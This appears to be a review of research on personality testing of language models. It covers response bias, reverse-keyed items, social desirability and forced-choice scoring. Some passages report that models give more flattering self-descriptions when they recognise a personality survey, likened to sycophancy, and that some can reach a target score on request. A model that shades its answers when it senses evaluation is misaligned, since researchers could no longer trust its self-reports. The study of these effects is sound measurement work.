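ρ = (B − T) / (B + T), and so (1 + ρ) / 2 = B / (B + T),

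which is the share of the systematic variation between respondents that comes from bias. It is 0 when ρ is −1, one half when ρ is 0, and 1 when ρ is +1. For the five traits it came to 81% to 90% in models and 9% to 16% in people. Leftover noise pulls correlations toward 0 and the shares toward 50%, so the real gap is probably a little wider.

Five of the models gave the same number to all 300 items. Without those models, the correlations fell to between +.55 and +.74, which still implies that bias accounts for more than three quarters of the variation. The bias does not come from models misreading negations such as "don't", because no correlation changed by more than .08 when Meyer and colleagues dropped the reverse-keyed items that contain one.

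The 81% to 90% figure depends on the spread of both biases and traits, so it rises if biases vary more or if traits vary less. If a group of models has biases with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and trait levels with a standard deviation of 0.2, bias accounts for 86% of the variation. If those models are then given personas that widen the standard deviation of trait levels to 1 point, the share drops to 20%, although every model is exactly as biased as before. The trait estimates in the study did cluster near the midpoint, so part of the contrast with people is that models in their default state gave similar trait estimates on this inventory.

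The 81% to 90% figure also describes raw answers. Because 40% of this inventory's items are reverse-keyed, most of the bias cancels in scoring, and the ordinary score contains only a fifth of it. The figure therefore can't be read as the share of the gap between two models' published scores on this inventory that is an artifact. Much less of the bias cancels on an inventory with few reverse-keyed items, and Meyer and colleagues found that many widely used instruments are of that kind.

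More capable models were less biased, up to a point. Among the open-weight models, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −.14 and −.25, depending on the trait, and was never statistically significant. Proprietary models were less biased than open-weight ones, with an average absolute bias of 0.23 against 0.48 across 14 personality and risk-taking instruments. The average person's was 0.09. Proprietary models matched the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness but were about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Ten proprietary models are too few for firm conclusions, and Meyer and colleagues treat that comparison as descriptive.

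An earlier, smaller study found the same pattern. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 50-item Big Five test to three models. They flipped the scores on the reverse-keyed items and subtracted the mean of those items from the mean of the forward-keyed items. The difference, which equals twice the bias b, was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the bias was about +0.3 for GPT-4 and +0.75 for the other two. The average bias across a million people was close to zero, but about one person in nine had a larger bias than GPT-4.

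### Why lopsided tests look reliable

Bias can make a test look more reliable than it is. After answers to reverse-keyed items are flipped, two items with the same keying share both the trait and the bias, and both make their scores rise and fall together. Two items with opposite keying still share the trait, but the bias raises one score and lowers the other. In a long test, the average covariance between items therefore comes to T + (1 − 2p)²B, where T is the variance of the trait, B is the variance of the bias and p is the proportion of reverse-keyed items. All of the bias counts as agreement between items when none are reverse-keyed, and none of it does when half are.

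Meyer and colleagues tested for a habit of answering high or low using the five Big Five scales and 24 measures of risk-taking. Across these 29 instruments, average agreement between items fell as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose, with a correlation of −.95 for models and −.41 for people. On instruments where nearly all items were keyed in the same direction, models' answers to any two items correlated at .61 on average, and Cronbach's alpha was .85 to .96, which psychologists would normally consider good to excellent. On balanced instruments, with similar numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha was −.52 on one behavioural task.

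Some of this steepness follows from the formula once bias dominates, so the −.95 mostly reflects the first finding and is only partly new evidence. It does broaden the evidence, covering risk-taking as well as personality, and choices as well as ratings. The result also held in ten variants of the procedure, with correlations from −.83 to −.95. In some, the model could see its earlier answers. In others, the researchers read token probabilities instead of text or reversed the answer scale for every item. Reversing the whole scale doesn't remove the bias, because a preference for high numbers then lowers every score instead of raising it, and the items still move together.

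A high alpha is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researcher keyed the items. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which used 37 models as stand-ins for people answering workplace questionnaires, found that alpha was higher for the models than for people in 79% of its comparisons, and attributed this to the narrow range of answers the models used. But a narrow range cannot raise alpha by itself, since alpha depends on how much of the variation the items share. A tendency to answer high or low across items could explain the result at least as well.

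Mixed keying doesn't separate a trait from a habit of answering high or low either if the scoring ignores the keying. Contreras reverse-keyed about half of the items, then aligned each item by the sign of its loading, which shows whether its answers rose or fell with the rest of the factor. If models differ mainly in how high they answer, a forward-keyed item and its opposite will move together, the procedure will score them in the same direction, and alpha will be high. The study's alphas of .930 and above can't rule this out, though nothing shows that it happened.

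### Labels and positions in two-option tasks

A choice between two options has no high or low end, but a model can still favor a label or position. In a lottery task, the respondent chooses between a safe option and a risky one. If the risky option is always B, a model that tends to pick B will appear to prefer risk. Meyer and colleagues treat problems where B is risky as forward-keyed and problems where A is risky as reverse-keyed, then use the same two formulas to separate a preference for risk from a preference for a letter. Bias was larger on the risk instruments, which included both questionnaires and choices, than on the personality inventory (0.51 versus 0.30).

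*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that every model it tested favoured whichever answer was labelled "A" in questions from a US census survey. When the researchers averaged over all possible orders of the answers, the base models (those without further training as assistants) chose almost evenly among the options.

Yes-or-no questions are harder to interpret because a model that answers "yes" may be judging the case, favouring the word "yes", or favouring the option printed first. Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these by having ten models judge moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. The questions asked either whether the model approved or whether it opposed, and listed either "yes" or "no" first. For each printed order, Huang measured how far the verdict shifted toward the side that "yes" represented,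 on a scale from −1 to 1. A model that gives the same verdict under both wordings scores 0. Half the sum of the two scores is the effect of the word, and half the difference is the effect of its position.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −.91 when "yes" was printed first. Of that, −.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −.21 from a preference for the last option. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only −.08, but it favoured the affirmative verdict by .42 when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and varied which letter and position went with each verdict. That is close to what survey researchers call acquiescence, and swapping letters and positions would not have removed it.

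The problem persists in newer models. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested eight, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on moral stories in six languages. Every model leaned toward "no" on plain yes-or-no questions in every language. When the models chose between two lettered statements, they leaned slightly toward the second one and, separately, toward the one that repeated the term in the question. Reversing the order of the statements corrects for the preference for position but not for the preference for the repeated term.

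These studies concern moral judgments and surveys, but the order of options can also affect choices between qualities. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) had models choose which of two attributes a future update should improve. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, swapping the two options reversed the winner in nearly half of the pairs that had a clear winner, while GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4 31B were hardly affected. Presenting every pair in both orders cancels the preference for a position, but a pair then counts as a tie if the two orders give different winners. These ties pull a position-sensitive model's scores toward 50%, which makes it appear to have no strong preferences.

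A model that always picks "A" may have no preference between the two options. *Utility Engineering* (2025) suggests that some models express indifference this way when the prompt allows only two answers. In its example, GPT-4o always picked "A" at one sum of money but switched when the researchers made the sum much larger or smaller. If so, the letter decides only close calls. Label bias would then be least harmful when a model has clear preferences and most harmful in a personality test that pairs statements the model finds about equally fitting.

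### What else the bias estimate could be picking up

The word "acquiescence" fits only some of the models. Sühr and colleagues had suspected that training on human feedback teaches models to agree, since people may prefer models that agree with them, and all three of their models did lean that way. But among the 56 models of Meyer and colleagues, some leaned high and others low, which a general push toward agreement wouldn't produce. Each model's leaning was stable on a given kind of instrument, so it isn't noise. Socially desirable responding doesn't explain the leanings either, because it raises forward-keyed conscientiousness answers and lowers reverse-keyed ones, so this framework counts it as part of the trait.

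Other studies also fail to find a simple tendency to agree. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) was the first to look for acquiescence in models, and found that the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 shifted in opposite directions. Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid. Rephrasing an English either-or question as a yes-or-no question raised the number of answers on the "no" side by 31% to 203% in five models. Four of the five also said "no" more often when the question was "Do you disagree ...?", where "no" means agreement, so they favoured the word itself. The pattern didn't carry over to German or Polish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly toward "yes" and others toward "no".

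A harder objection is that b may not measure what Meyer and colleagues say it does, a tendency that operates regardless of an item's content. The estimate shows only that the answers don't follow the keying, and this can happen because of the content when items presuppose a human life. For example, a model might reject both "I like to go to parties" and "I prefer a quiet evening at home" because it has neither parties nor evenings. Its bias estimate would be strongly negative, although it had read both statements and answered them sensibly.

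Results from Plisiecki and colleagues support this worry. The researchers found a single dimension, which they tied partly to claims of inner experience. If it were only a habit of answering high or low, raw answers to almost every item should rise along it. Answers to items about emotional overwhelm did rise, but answers to items about impulsivity and loneliness fell. Models also disagreed less about items on imagery and inner speech when the prompt told them to answer as a typical human. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that many items assume a body or a will, but their two-part model can only count a consistent refusal to claim human experiences as part of b. How much of b comes from such refusals is unknown.

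Two design choices limit how far the findings generalize. First, the models always gave their most probable answer (temperature zero), so a model that was nearly undecided between 2 and 4 would look certain. This probably matters little for the reliability result, which also held when the researchers used token probabilities. Meyer and colleagues think sampling would change little elsewhere, but they didn't test it. Second, the researchers tested models in their default state. Results from assigned personas could differ a great deal, because personas add trait variation. However, Sühr and colleagues found that even with personas, only GPT-4 showed any separation between forward- and reverse-keyed items, and that separation was limited.

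In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) found stable differences between models that a general tendency to rate high or low can't explain. They had ten open-weight models rate over 100,000 words on qualities such as concreteness and morality, which produced 74.9 million ratings. They split the variation into what all models agreed on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's particular reaction to each word, and noise. The particular reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. A model's reactions on one quality were also better predicted by its own reactions on the others than by another model's. Word ratings aren't personality traits, and whether these reactions predict behaviour is an open question.

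### Reversing the scale on half the items

Writing good reverse-keyed items is hard work, so Meyer and colleagues propose an easier method, which they haven't tested. The researcher would keep the same items but reverse the answer scale on half of them, so that 5 means strong agreement on some items and strong disagreement on others. A preference for high numbers would then raise the scores on half of the items and lower them on the other half, just as it does with reverse-keyed items.

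The closest existing practice comes from opinion research. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the scale for half of the sampled answers to each question, then mapped those answers back to the original scale. Average answers in the two directions differed by about .20 on a 0-to-1 scale, and models favoured options later in the list. Combining both directions balances out this preference within each question. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) suggests that a single fixed correction wouldn't work for every model. When it reversed the options of a depression questionnaire, scores fell for GPT-4o mini and Llama and rose slightly for Qwen.

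Reversing the scale can only cancel a preference for numbers, letters or positions. If a model favours the words "strongly agree", the preference moves with the words, and an inventory of forward-keyed items still gives scores that are too high. Reversal may also confuse models, as it sometimes did with GPT-3.5-Turbo when 1 stood for strong agreement. Reverse-keyed items cancel both kinds of preference, which is a good reason to keep using them even though they seem to make scores slightly less reliable in people.

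## Socially desirable answers on rating scales

Reverse-keyed items correct for a habit of answering high or low, but not for a respondent who reads each item and chooses the flattering answer over the accurate one. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding. On Big Five tests, it raises scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and lowers them for neuroticism. Okada and colleagues liken it to sycophancy, except that the model adapts to society's norms rather than one user's views.

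The definition assumes a true answer to compare with. For a person, researchers can ask friends or colleagues what the person is like. For a model without an assigned persona, there is no agreed true answer, and researchers have used the term for three different observations.

A model has a socially desirable profile by default. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness on a scale from 1 to 5, against 3.55 for people, and 2.11 for neuroticism, against 3.04. Its openness and agreeableness were also about one human standard deviation above the human average, while its extraversion, at 3.10, was slightly below average. This profile could be a fair description, since developers train chatbots to be patient, careful and even-tempered, so the scores alone don't show any distortion.

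In other studies, a model's answers become more desirable when the prompt makes a personality test easy to recognise or tells the model to make a good impression. Okada and colleagues told nine models to make a good impression as they rated statements, and all nine shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits. These shifts are easier to interpret than a default profile because the researcher compares the model with itself. But they can miss a lot of desirable answering, because a model that already gives itself 4.7 by default has almost no room to shift, however flattering its answers are.

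Rating scales allow socially desirable answers because respondents rate each item independently. Giving "Make plans and stick to them" a 7 doesn't limit the rating a respondent can give "Cheer people up", so a respondent can claim every good quality and deny every bad one. The respondent doesn't need to know which trait an item measures, only whether the statement sounds good.

### The same items in larger batches

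In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave the first broad demonstration that models change their answers when they can recognise a test. They used a 100-item Big Five inventory with a five-point scale and varied how many items the model saw at once, from a single item in a fresh session to 20 items together. The model had to return one number for each item, and they ran each condition 30 times. The table shows GPT-4's scores, with the shifts measured in standard deviations of human scores.

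| Trait | One item at a time | 20 items together | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five traits moved in the desirable direction, by 1.20 standard deviations on average, which would take an average person to about the 88th percentile. In Stanford HAI's interview *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Salecha compared the effect to an average person suddenly reaching the 90th percentile for extraversion after five questions. The published numbers imply about the 81st percentile for extraversion after 20 questions, though openness and conscientiousness pass the 90th.

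Salecha and colleagues gave eight models questionnaire items one at a time and ten at a time, and every model's answers were more socially desirable with ten. The average shift was 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.48 for GPT-3.5. The other four, including Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2, shifted by 0.18 to 0.37. Within each family the newer or larger model shifted more, but eight models are too few to tell whether size or release date matters.

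Two results suggest that the shift comes from models recognizing that they are taking a personality survey. When Salecha and colleagues showed the models five randomly chosen items and asked where they came from, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time. PaLM 2 did so 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%, and both shifted much less than GPT-4. Recognition only loosely tracks the size of the shift, though, since Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 shifted by quite different amounts. The second result is stronger evidence. When the prompt told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey, its answers to single items shifted about as much as when it saw five items at once, so seeing several items together can't have caused the shift in that condition.

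Paraphrased items produced similar shifts, so memorised wording doesn't explain the effect. It also held when the items were in random order and at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. But a model can have learned a test without relying on its exact wording. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested models for knowledge of the items in widely used inventories, including the 44-item Big Five Inventory, knowledge of how to score them, and the ability to reach a target score on request. Most of the models had some of this knowledge. A model that can reach a target score can produce a flattering profile, but that doesn't show that it does so unasked.

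### What the single-item answers represent

The batch design rests on the assumption that a model's answers to single items are unguarded, which there is some reason to doubt. GPT-4's scores for single items lay between 2.87 and 3.64, close to the midpoint of 3, and extraversion was exactly 3.00. A model that has no context for a question about itself may pick a noncommittal number. If so, part of the shift in scores would come from the model going from no profile to having one.

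Results from health questionnaires strengthen this doubt. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1 complete questionnaires on anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle as a random member of the public. The models saw either one item per session or all items together, 100 times each. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, they gave significantly healthier answers when they saw the items together. GPT-4o's anxiety score fell from 13.0 to 7.6 out of 21.

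The average in the general population, however, is about 3. The model's answers to isolated items were therefore implausible, and seeing the whole questionnaire brought it closer to the person it was supposed to play. All 14 significant shifts also brought the models closer to the population averages that O'Malley lists. O'Malley gives those averages only for orientation, because they come from particular national samples, and did not test the models against them. Still, a shift toward socially desirable answers may make a model more accurate when the persona is an ordinary, mostly healthy person.

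O'Malley lists three possible causes: the model recognises that someone is evaluating it, a longer prompt pulls its answers toward clinical language, or a mix of items draws them toward the middle of the scale. The study's design can't distinguish between these causes. A pull toward the middle would not explain every result, because GPT-4o already answered near the bottom of the scale when asked about alcohol in isolation. GPT-4o mini was an exception, reporting more drinking when it saw all the items and scoring 5.2 instead of 2.5.

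Batch size doesn't affect all newer models in the same way. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) addressed models as therapy clients in *When AI Takes the Couch*. Several GPT-5-generation versions of ChatGPT reported symptoms when given one item at a time but almost none when given the whole questionnaire at once, whereas Gemini 3.0 Pro reported severe anxiety both ways. The therapy setting makes these scores a poor guide to ordinary use, but they suggest that no fixed correction for batch size would work across models, as O'Malley also concludes from the OpenAI results.

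### Before and after instruction tuning

The training that turns a base model into an assistant may give it a socially desirable default profile. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personality Without Persons?*. They first assessed five Big Five inventories for content validity, meaning how well the items suit what is being tested. The original items, written for humans, fell short, but versions adapted for language models could pass. The team then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Among models tested in both base and instruction-tuned versions, the tuned versions' scores were systematically more desirable.

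Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores, so the standard deviation between models was about 0.17 times that of all the scores. Four of the five traits also had correlations of at least .92 with one another, so their separate scores carried little more information than a single score would. Social desirability would produce this pattern, since a model that gives flattering answers does so for every trait. A habit of answering high would also produce it if most of the items for those traits were forward-keyed.

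In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. Each model answered every item 27 times, across three system prompts, three temperatures and three runs. The tuned versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, but extraversion and conscientiousness didn't differ significantly, so tuning did not raise every desirable trait. Han and colleagues put the gap in openness at about 1.5 standard deviations, but that number is a coefficient from a logistic regression predicting whether a model is tuned from its trait scores, not a difference between group averages. The direction of the differences is therefore more reliable than their size.

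Comparisons with base models also mix two effects of tuning. On the census questions described earlier, base models chose almost evenly among the options, and answers like that average out near the midpoint. Tuning therefore teaches the model to answer the question, and it may also teach the model to describe itself flatteringly. Han and colleagues found that the tuned models' answers varied less on every Big Five trait except agreeableness, as one would expect if some of the change came from answering more consistently. Separating the two effects would require a model that had learned to answer questionnaires without learning to be a pleasant assistant, and ordinary instruction tuning teaches both together.

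### Why balanced keying does not help

Salecha and colleagues tried reverse-keyed items as a remedy. With the standard inventory, GPT-4's scores shifted by about 0.8 points when it received items in batches of 20 instead of one at a time. The shift was 0.76 points (1.15 human standard deviations) when every item was forward-keyed and 0.37 points (0.54 standard deviations) when every item was reverse-keyed.

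If larger batches only made GPT-4 more inclined to agree, its scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness would have fallen on the reverse-keyed version. They still moved in the desirable direction, so increased agreement can't fully explain the shift. Averaging the original and reverse-keyed versions cancels any increase in agreement, assuming the effects add up, and leaves a shift of about 0.57 points, which a balanced test would still show. The reverse-keyed version relied on negations, which models may read less reliably, so misreading could also explain some of the reduction in the shift.

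The reason lies in what keying can detect. Take a trait that people admire, such as agreeableness, and let d be the amount by which a respondent shifts every answer in the flattering direction. With trait level θ, bias b and scale midpoint m as before, the mean answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are

F = θ + d + b

R = 2m − θ − d + b

The two formulas that separate trait from bias now give θ + d for the trait and b for the bias, so the bias estimate is correct but the trait score includes all of d. For neuroticism, the trait score is θ − d. Adding more reverse-keyed items doesn't help, because reversing an item reverses the effect of flattery along with the effect of the trait.

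If a model gives 5 to "Have a good word for everyone" and 1 to "Cut others to pieces", its bias estimate is 0 and its agreeableness score is 5, the maximum. The ratings would be the same whether the model is kind in its conversations, learned in training to describe itself as kind regardless of how it behaves in them, or recognised a personality item and gave the answer that sounds best.

Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the questionnaire, and the available evidence doesn't favour the first. Contreras suggests that training gives models a coherent "helpful assistant" self-description without making their behaviour match it. The broadest factor in that inventory, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, drew on 11 of the 12 kinds of behaviour in the items, but it correlated only .18 with human raters' judgements of the same models. The flattering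 answers may not be self-promotion either, since in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026), models also credited another person with kinder motives than human raters did.

A questionnaire could separate desirability from the trait if some of its forward-keyed items described unflattering signs of the trait. Two invented examples are "Give in to people when I shouldn't" for agreeableness and "Redo work that was already good enough" for conscientiousness. A respondent who only wanted to look good would reject these items, while one who was high on the trait might accept them. Most items in standard inventories are not like this, because people usually describe a conscientious person by listing admirable qualities.

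### How this fits with the finding on response bias

Meyer and colleagues attributed 81% to 90% of the variation between models to response bias, which seems to leave little room for desirability. But their figure is about differences between models, and a desirable shift that all models share creates no differences. It moves the average. Three invented models show how both can hold at once:

| Invented model | Agreeableness, including the shift | Bias | Forward mean | Reverse mean, before flipping |
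|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | +0.5 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| B | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| C | 4.2 | −0.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 |

The forward and reverse means of the three models rise and fall together, so an analysis of variation would attribute every difference between the models to bias. All three score 4.2 on agreeableness, well above the human average, and subtracting the same amount from all three scores would not change the analysis.

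Real models don't all shift by the same amount, and Meyer and colleagues' method counts the differences as trait variation. These differences may not be large. Across the eight models that Salecha and colleagues compared, the shift between one item and ten had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. That matches the spread of trait levels in the earlier example where bias accounted for 86% of the variation, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and inventories.

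Meyer and colleagues gave each item in a fresh conversation and found trait estimates near the midpoint, rather than the flattering averages expected from models with a strong shift toward desirable answers. This is consistent with the batch experiment, where GPT-4's scores were also close to the midpoint when it received one item at a time. Researchers who give the items one by one will therefore tend to see modest profiles that differ mainly in bias, while those who give the whole inventory at once may see flattering ones.

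Whether response bias or social desirability does more harm depends on the claim. Response bias is the main concern when ranking models by conscientiousness on a test with few reverse-keyed items, because a shift toward flattering answers that all models share doesn't change the ranking. A claim that chatbots are more conscientious than people is vulnerable to social desirability, because balanced keying doesn't remove it from the average.

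## How forced-choice questions are built and scored

Even with balanced keying, a respondent can claim every good quality on a rating scale. A forced choice between two equally flattering statements prevents this, at least in principle, because the respondent can't give both the top mark. This works only if the researcher has matched the statements well. But choices don't directly give trait levels, and psychologists have spent decades trying to recover them.

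Okada and colleagues built a forced-choice inventory for language models from 30 graded pairs of statements. For the inventory in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) had models rank the three statements in each block against one another.

### Collecting statements and rating how good they sound

Both teams started from existing lists of Big Five statements. Li and colleagues used all 120 statements of a public inventory, 24 for each trait. Okada and colleagues took a list of 100 and dropped two about voting, since those answers also depend on political views and eligibility. The keying of the list limits which questions a researcher can build from it. In the 120-statement list, 18 of the 24 extraversion statements are forward-keyed, and only 7 of the 24 agreeableness statements are.

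The next step is to rate how desirable each statement sounds. Okada and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro how desirable each characteristic is for an adult, from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable), using the wording of earlier studies with human raters. Each model rated the whole list 30 times in shuffled batches of 25, and each statement's score is the mean of its 60 ratings. The two models' mean ratings correlated at .993.

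That is agreement between models, so the team also compared the models with people. Both models rated 100 personality adjectives that large human samples had already rated, and each model's ratings correlated at .95 with the human ones. Even with a correlation this high, ratings of individual statements can be off. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the typical difference would be about 0.6 points, several times the largest gap the team later allowed within a pair. The comparison also used single words, while the inventory uses statements.

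Li and colleagues took their ratings from the same six models they planned to test. Each model rated one statement at a time on a scale from 1 to 10, repeated this ten times per statement, and explained its ratings. The final score is the median across models, which limits the influence of any one model. The team also compared "I" and "you" versions of 37 statements, and the rating changed by more than one point in about 8% of comparisons.

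Bürkner, Schulte and Holling (2019), in *On the Statistical and Practical Limitations of Thurstonian IRT Models*, advise taking desirability ratings from the population that will take the test, and for the situation in which the test will be used. They note that being talkative may sound better in a salesperson than in an auditor. If the aim is to stop models from spotting the best answer, models are therefore the right raters. The situation is harder to match. Okada and colleagues asked what is desirable in an adult, which suits their study because their models were playing people, but it would suit a test of a model's default answers less well. "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily" both score 8.07 on their list, but a chatbot describing itself as an assistant might well rate the first as more desirable.

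### Grouping the statements into blocks

The simplest block is a pair from which the respondent picks one statement. Ranking three statements gives more information because it implies a choice between every pair. A respondent who ranks A first, C second and B third has chosen A over C, A over B and C over B. A block of n statements contains n(n − 1)/2 such comparisons, so a triplet has three and a block of four has six. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011), in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, note that these comparisons constrain each other. Anyone who ranks A above C and C above B must also rank A above B, so a triplet has six possible answers, not the eight that three independent choices would allow.

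Bigger blocks are also harder to answer, at least for people. In a think-aloud study that Bürkner and colleagues cite, about 24% of participants had some difficulty keeping three statements in mind.

*On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments* (Bürkner, 2022) shows that graded pairs carry more information about the traits than plain choices do. But the seven-point version includes the answer "About the same", so it doesn't strictly force a choice.

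For the ranked triplets, Li and colleagues told models that rank 1 meant "Very similar to me" and rank 3 meant "Not similar to me at all". These labels describe how well each statement fits, but the ranks measure only the order of the three. A model that would endorse all three statements on a rating scale therefore has to rank one of them as "Not similar to me at all".

Both teams put only statements about different traits in the same block. Li and colleagues assembled their blocks by hand, allowing statements in a block to differ by up to 2 points in desirability. They made five complete tests from the same 120 statements, grouping each statement with different ones in every test. The final score is the average over the five tests.

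When two statements are rated 2 points apart, a respondent who wanted to impress could easily pick the higher-rated one. On the list that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated, that is about the gap between "Am easy to satisfy" (6.63) and "Am skilled in handling social situations" (8.57).

Okada and colleagues used an optimisation program to choose the best-matched set of 30 pairs from several thousand possible pairs. The program first minimised the largest gap within any pair in the set, since minimising only the sum of squared gaps could let one badly matched pair through. Among the sets that met this limit, it then chose the one with the smallest sum, since the limit alone would allow every other pair to be nearly as bad as the worst.

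The program also had to use each statement at most once. Each trait had to appear in exactly 12 pairs, and each of the ten combinations of two traits in exactly three. Between 40% and 60% of the pairs had to be mixed-keyed, meaning they combine a forward-keyed statement with a reverse-keyed one. Within each trait, at least 30% of the statements had to be keyed in each direction. The resulting pairs have an average gap of 0.03 points. The largest gap, 0.18, is between "Believe that others have good intentions" and "Can say things beautifully".

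| | Li and colleagues | Okada and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Three statements, ranked | Two statements, compared on a 7-point scale |
| Desirability raters | The six models under test | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Largest gap within a block | Up to 2 points on a 1–10 scale | 0.18 points on a 1–9 scale |
| Matching | By hand | Two-stage optimisation |
| Length | Five tests of 40 blocks | One test of 30 blocks |
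| Position of statements | All six orders of each block | Left or right at random |
| Scoring | Points for ranks | Item response theory |

The last step in construction is to offset models' preference for certain positions. Showing every triplet in all six orders balances this preference within each block but takes 1,200 prompts for the five tests. Random placement takes fewer prompts but balances the preference only on average. If the program flips a coin for each of a trait's 12 pairs, the split between left and right will be 8 to 4 or more uneven about 39% of the time, so a preference for the right-hand side could still slightly raise or lower some trait scores in any one questionnaire.

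### Why the points always add up to the same total

The traditional way to score forced choices is to count them. Suppose all 60 statements in the 30 pairs were forward-keyed and the respondent picked one from each pair, earning a point for that statement's trait. Each trait appears in 12 pairs, so its score would range from 0 to 12, and the five scores would always add up to 30.

The table shows how this affects two invented respondents who always pick the statement that measures their stronger trait. Trait levels are in standard deviations from the average person.

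| Trait | Level of a respondent who is high on everything | Level of a respondent who is low on everything | Points for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | +2.4 | −1.6 | 12 |
| Agreeableness | +2.2 | −1.8 | 9 |
| Openness | +2.0 | −2.0 | 6 |
| Neuroticism | +1.8 | −2.2 | 3 |
| Extraversion | +1.6 | −2.4 | 0 |

The two respondents get identical scores because their traits rank in the same order. Both score 0 for extraversion, although one is more extraverted than about 95% of people. Ipsative scores like these can't show which of two respondents is more extraverted. Comparing respondents requires normative scores, which place them all on the same scale.

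A fixed total also distorts the correlations between traits. The variance of a sum of k scales, each with variance v and an average correlation r between them, is

kv + k(k − 1)rv.

A total that is the same for everyone has no variance. Setting the expression to zero gives

r = −1 / (k − 1).

With five equally variable scales, the average correlation between them has to be −.25, whatever the respondents are like. In people, agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness correlate positively, at .20 to .43 in the figures that Okada and colleagues used to create their personas. The distortion shrinks as the number of traits grows, and with 30 scales the average correlation has to be −.03.

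*How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) shows how scoring by counting choices distorts the results of a workplace test of 16 traits. The average correlation between traits was .22 when 610 people rated the statements and −.07 when the researchers counted the same people's choices. Counting choices also distorts correlations with outside measures, because positive correlations for some traits have to be offset by negative ones for others. Among 219 call-centre workers, every significant correlation between a rated trait and the year's bonus was positive. Counting choices produced significant negative correlations for flexibility (−.21) and persuasiveness (−.14), although the test's traits were all meant to help in such jobs.

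### What mixed keying changes

Mixed-keyed pairs loosen the constraint that trait scores add up to the same total for every respondent. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) describe the scoring in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* When both statements have the same keying, one trait gets a point and the other gets none. When the keying is mixed, choosing the forward-keyed statement gives both traits a point, because the respondent has accepted a sign of one trait and rejected a sign that the other is low, while choosing the reverse-keyed statement gives neither trait a point.

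The total score can vary when a question mixes forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements. Okada and colleagues' inventory has 18 same-keyed pairs and 12 mixed-keyed pairs. Counting choices would give 18 points for the same-keyed pairs and 0 to 24 for the mixed-keyed pairs, so totals could run from 18 to 42. Totals can also vary under the scoring Li and colleagues used. They gave 1, 0 and −1 points for first, second and third place and reversed the sign for reverse-keyed statements. A block of three forward-keyed statements always adds up to 0, but a block with a reverse-keyed statement in last place and two forward-keyed ones above it adds up to 2.

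The variation in the total score is less useful than it looks, because all 12 mixed-keyed pairs in Okada and colleagues' inventory involve neuroticism, which appears in no other pairs. High neuroticism sounds bad, so a forward-keyed neuroticism statement such as "Often feel blue" matches a reverse-keyed conscientiousness statement such as "Don't put my mind on the task at hand" in desirability. Renaming the trait "emotional stability" and flipping its keying would make all 30 pairs same-keyed and fix the total at 30 again.

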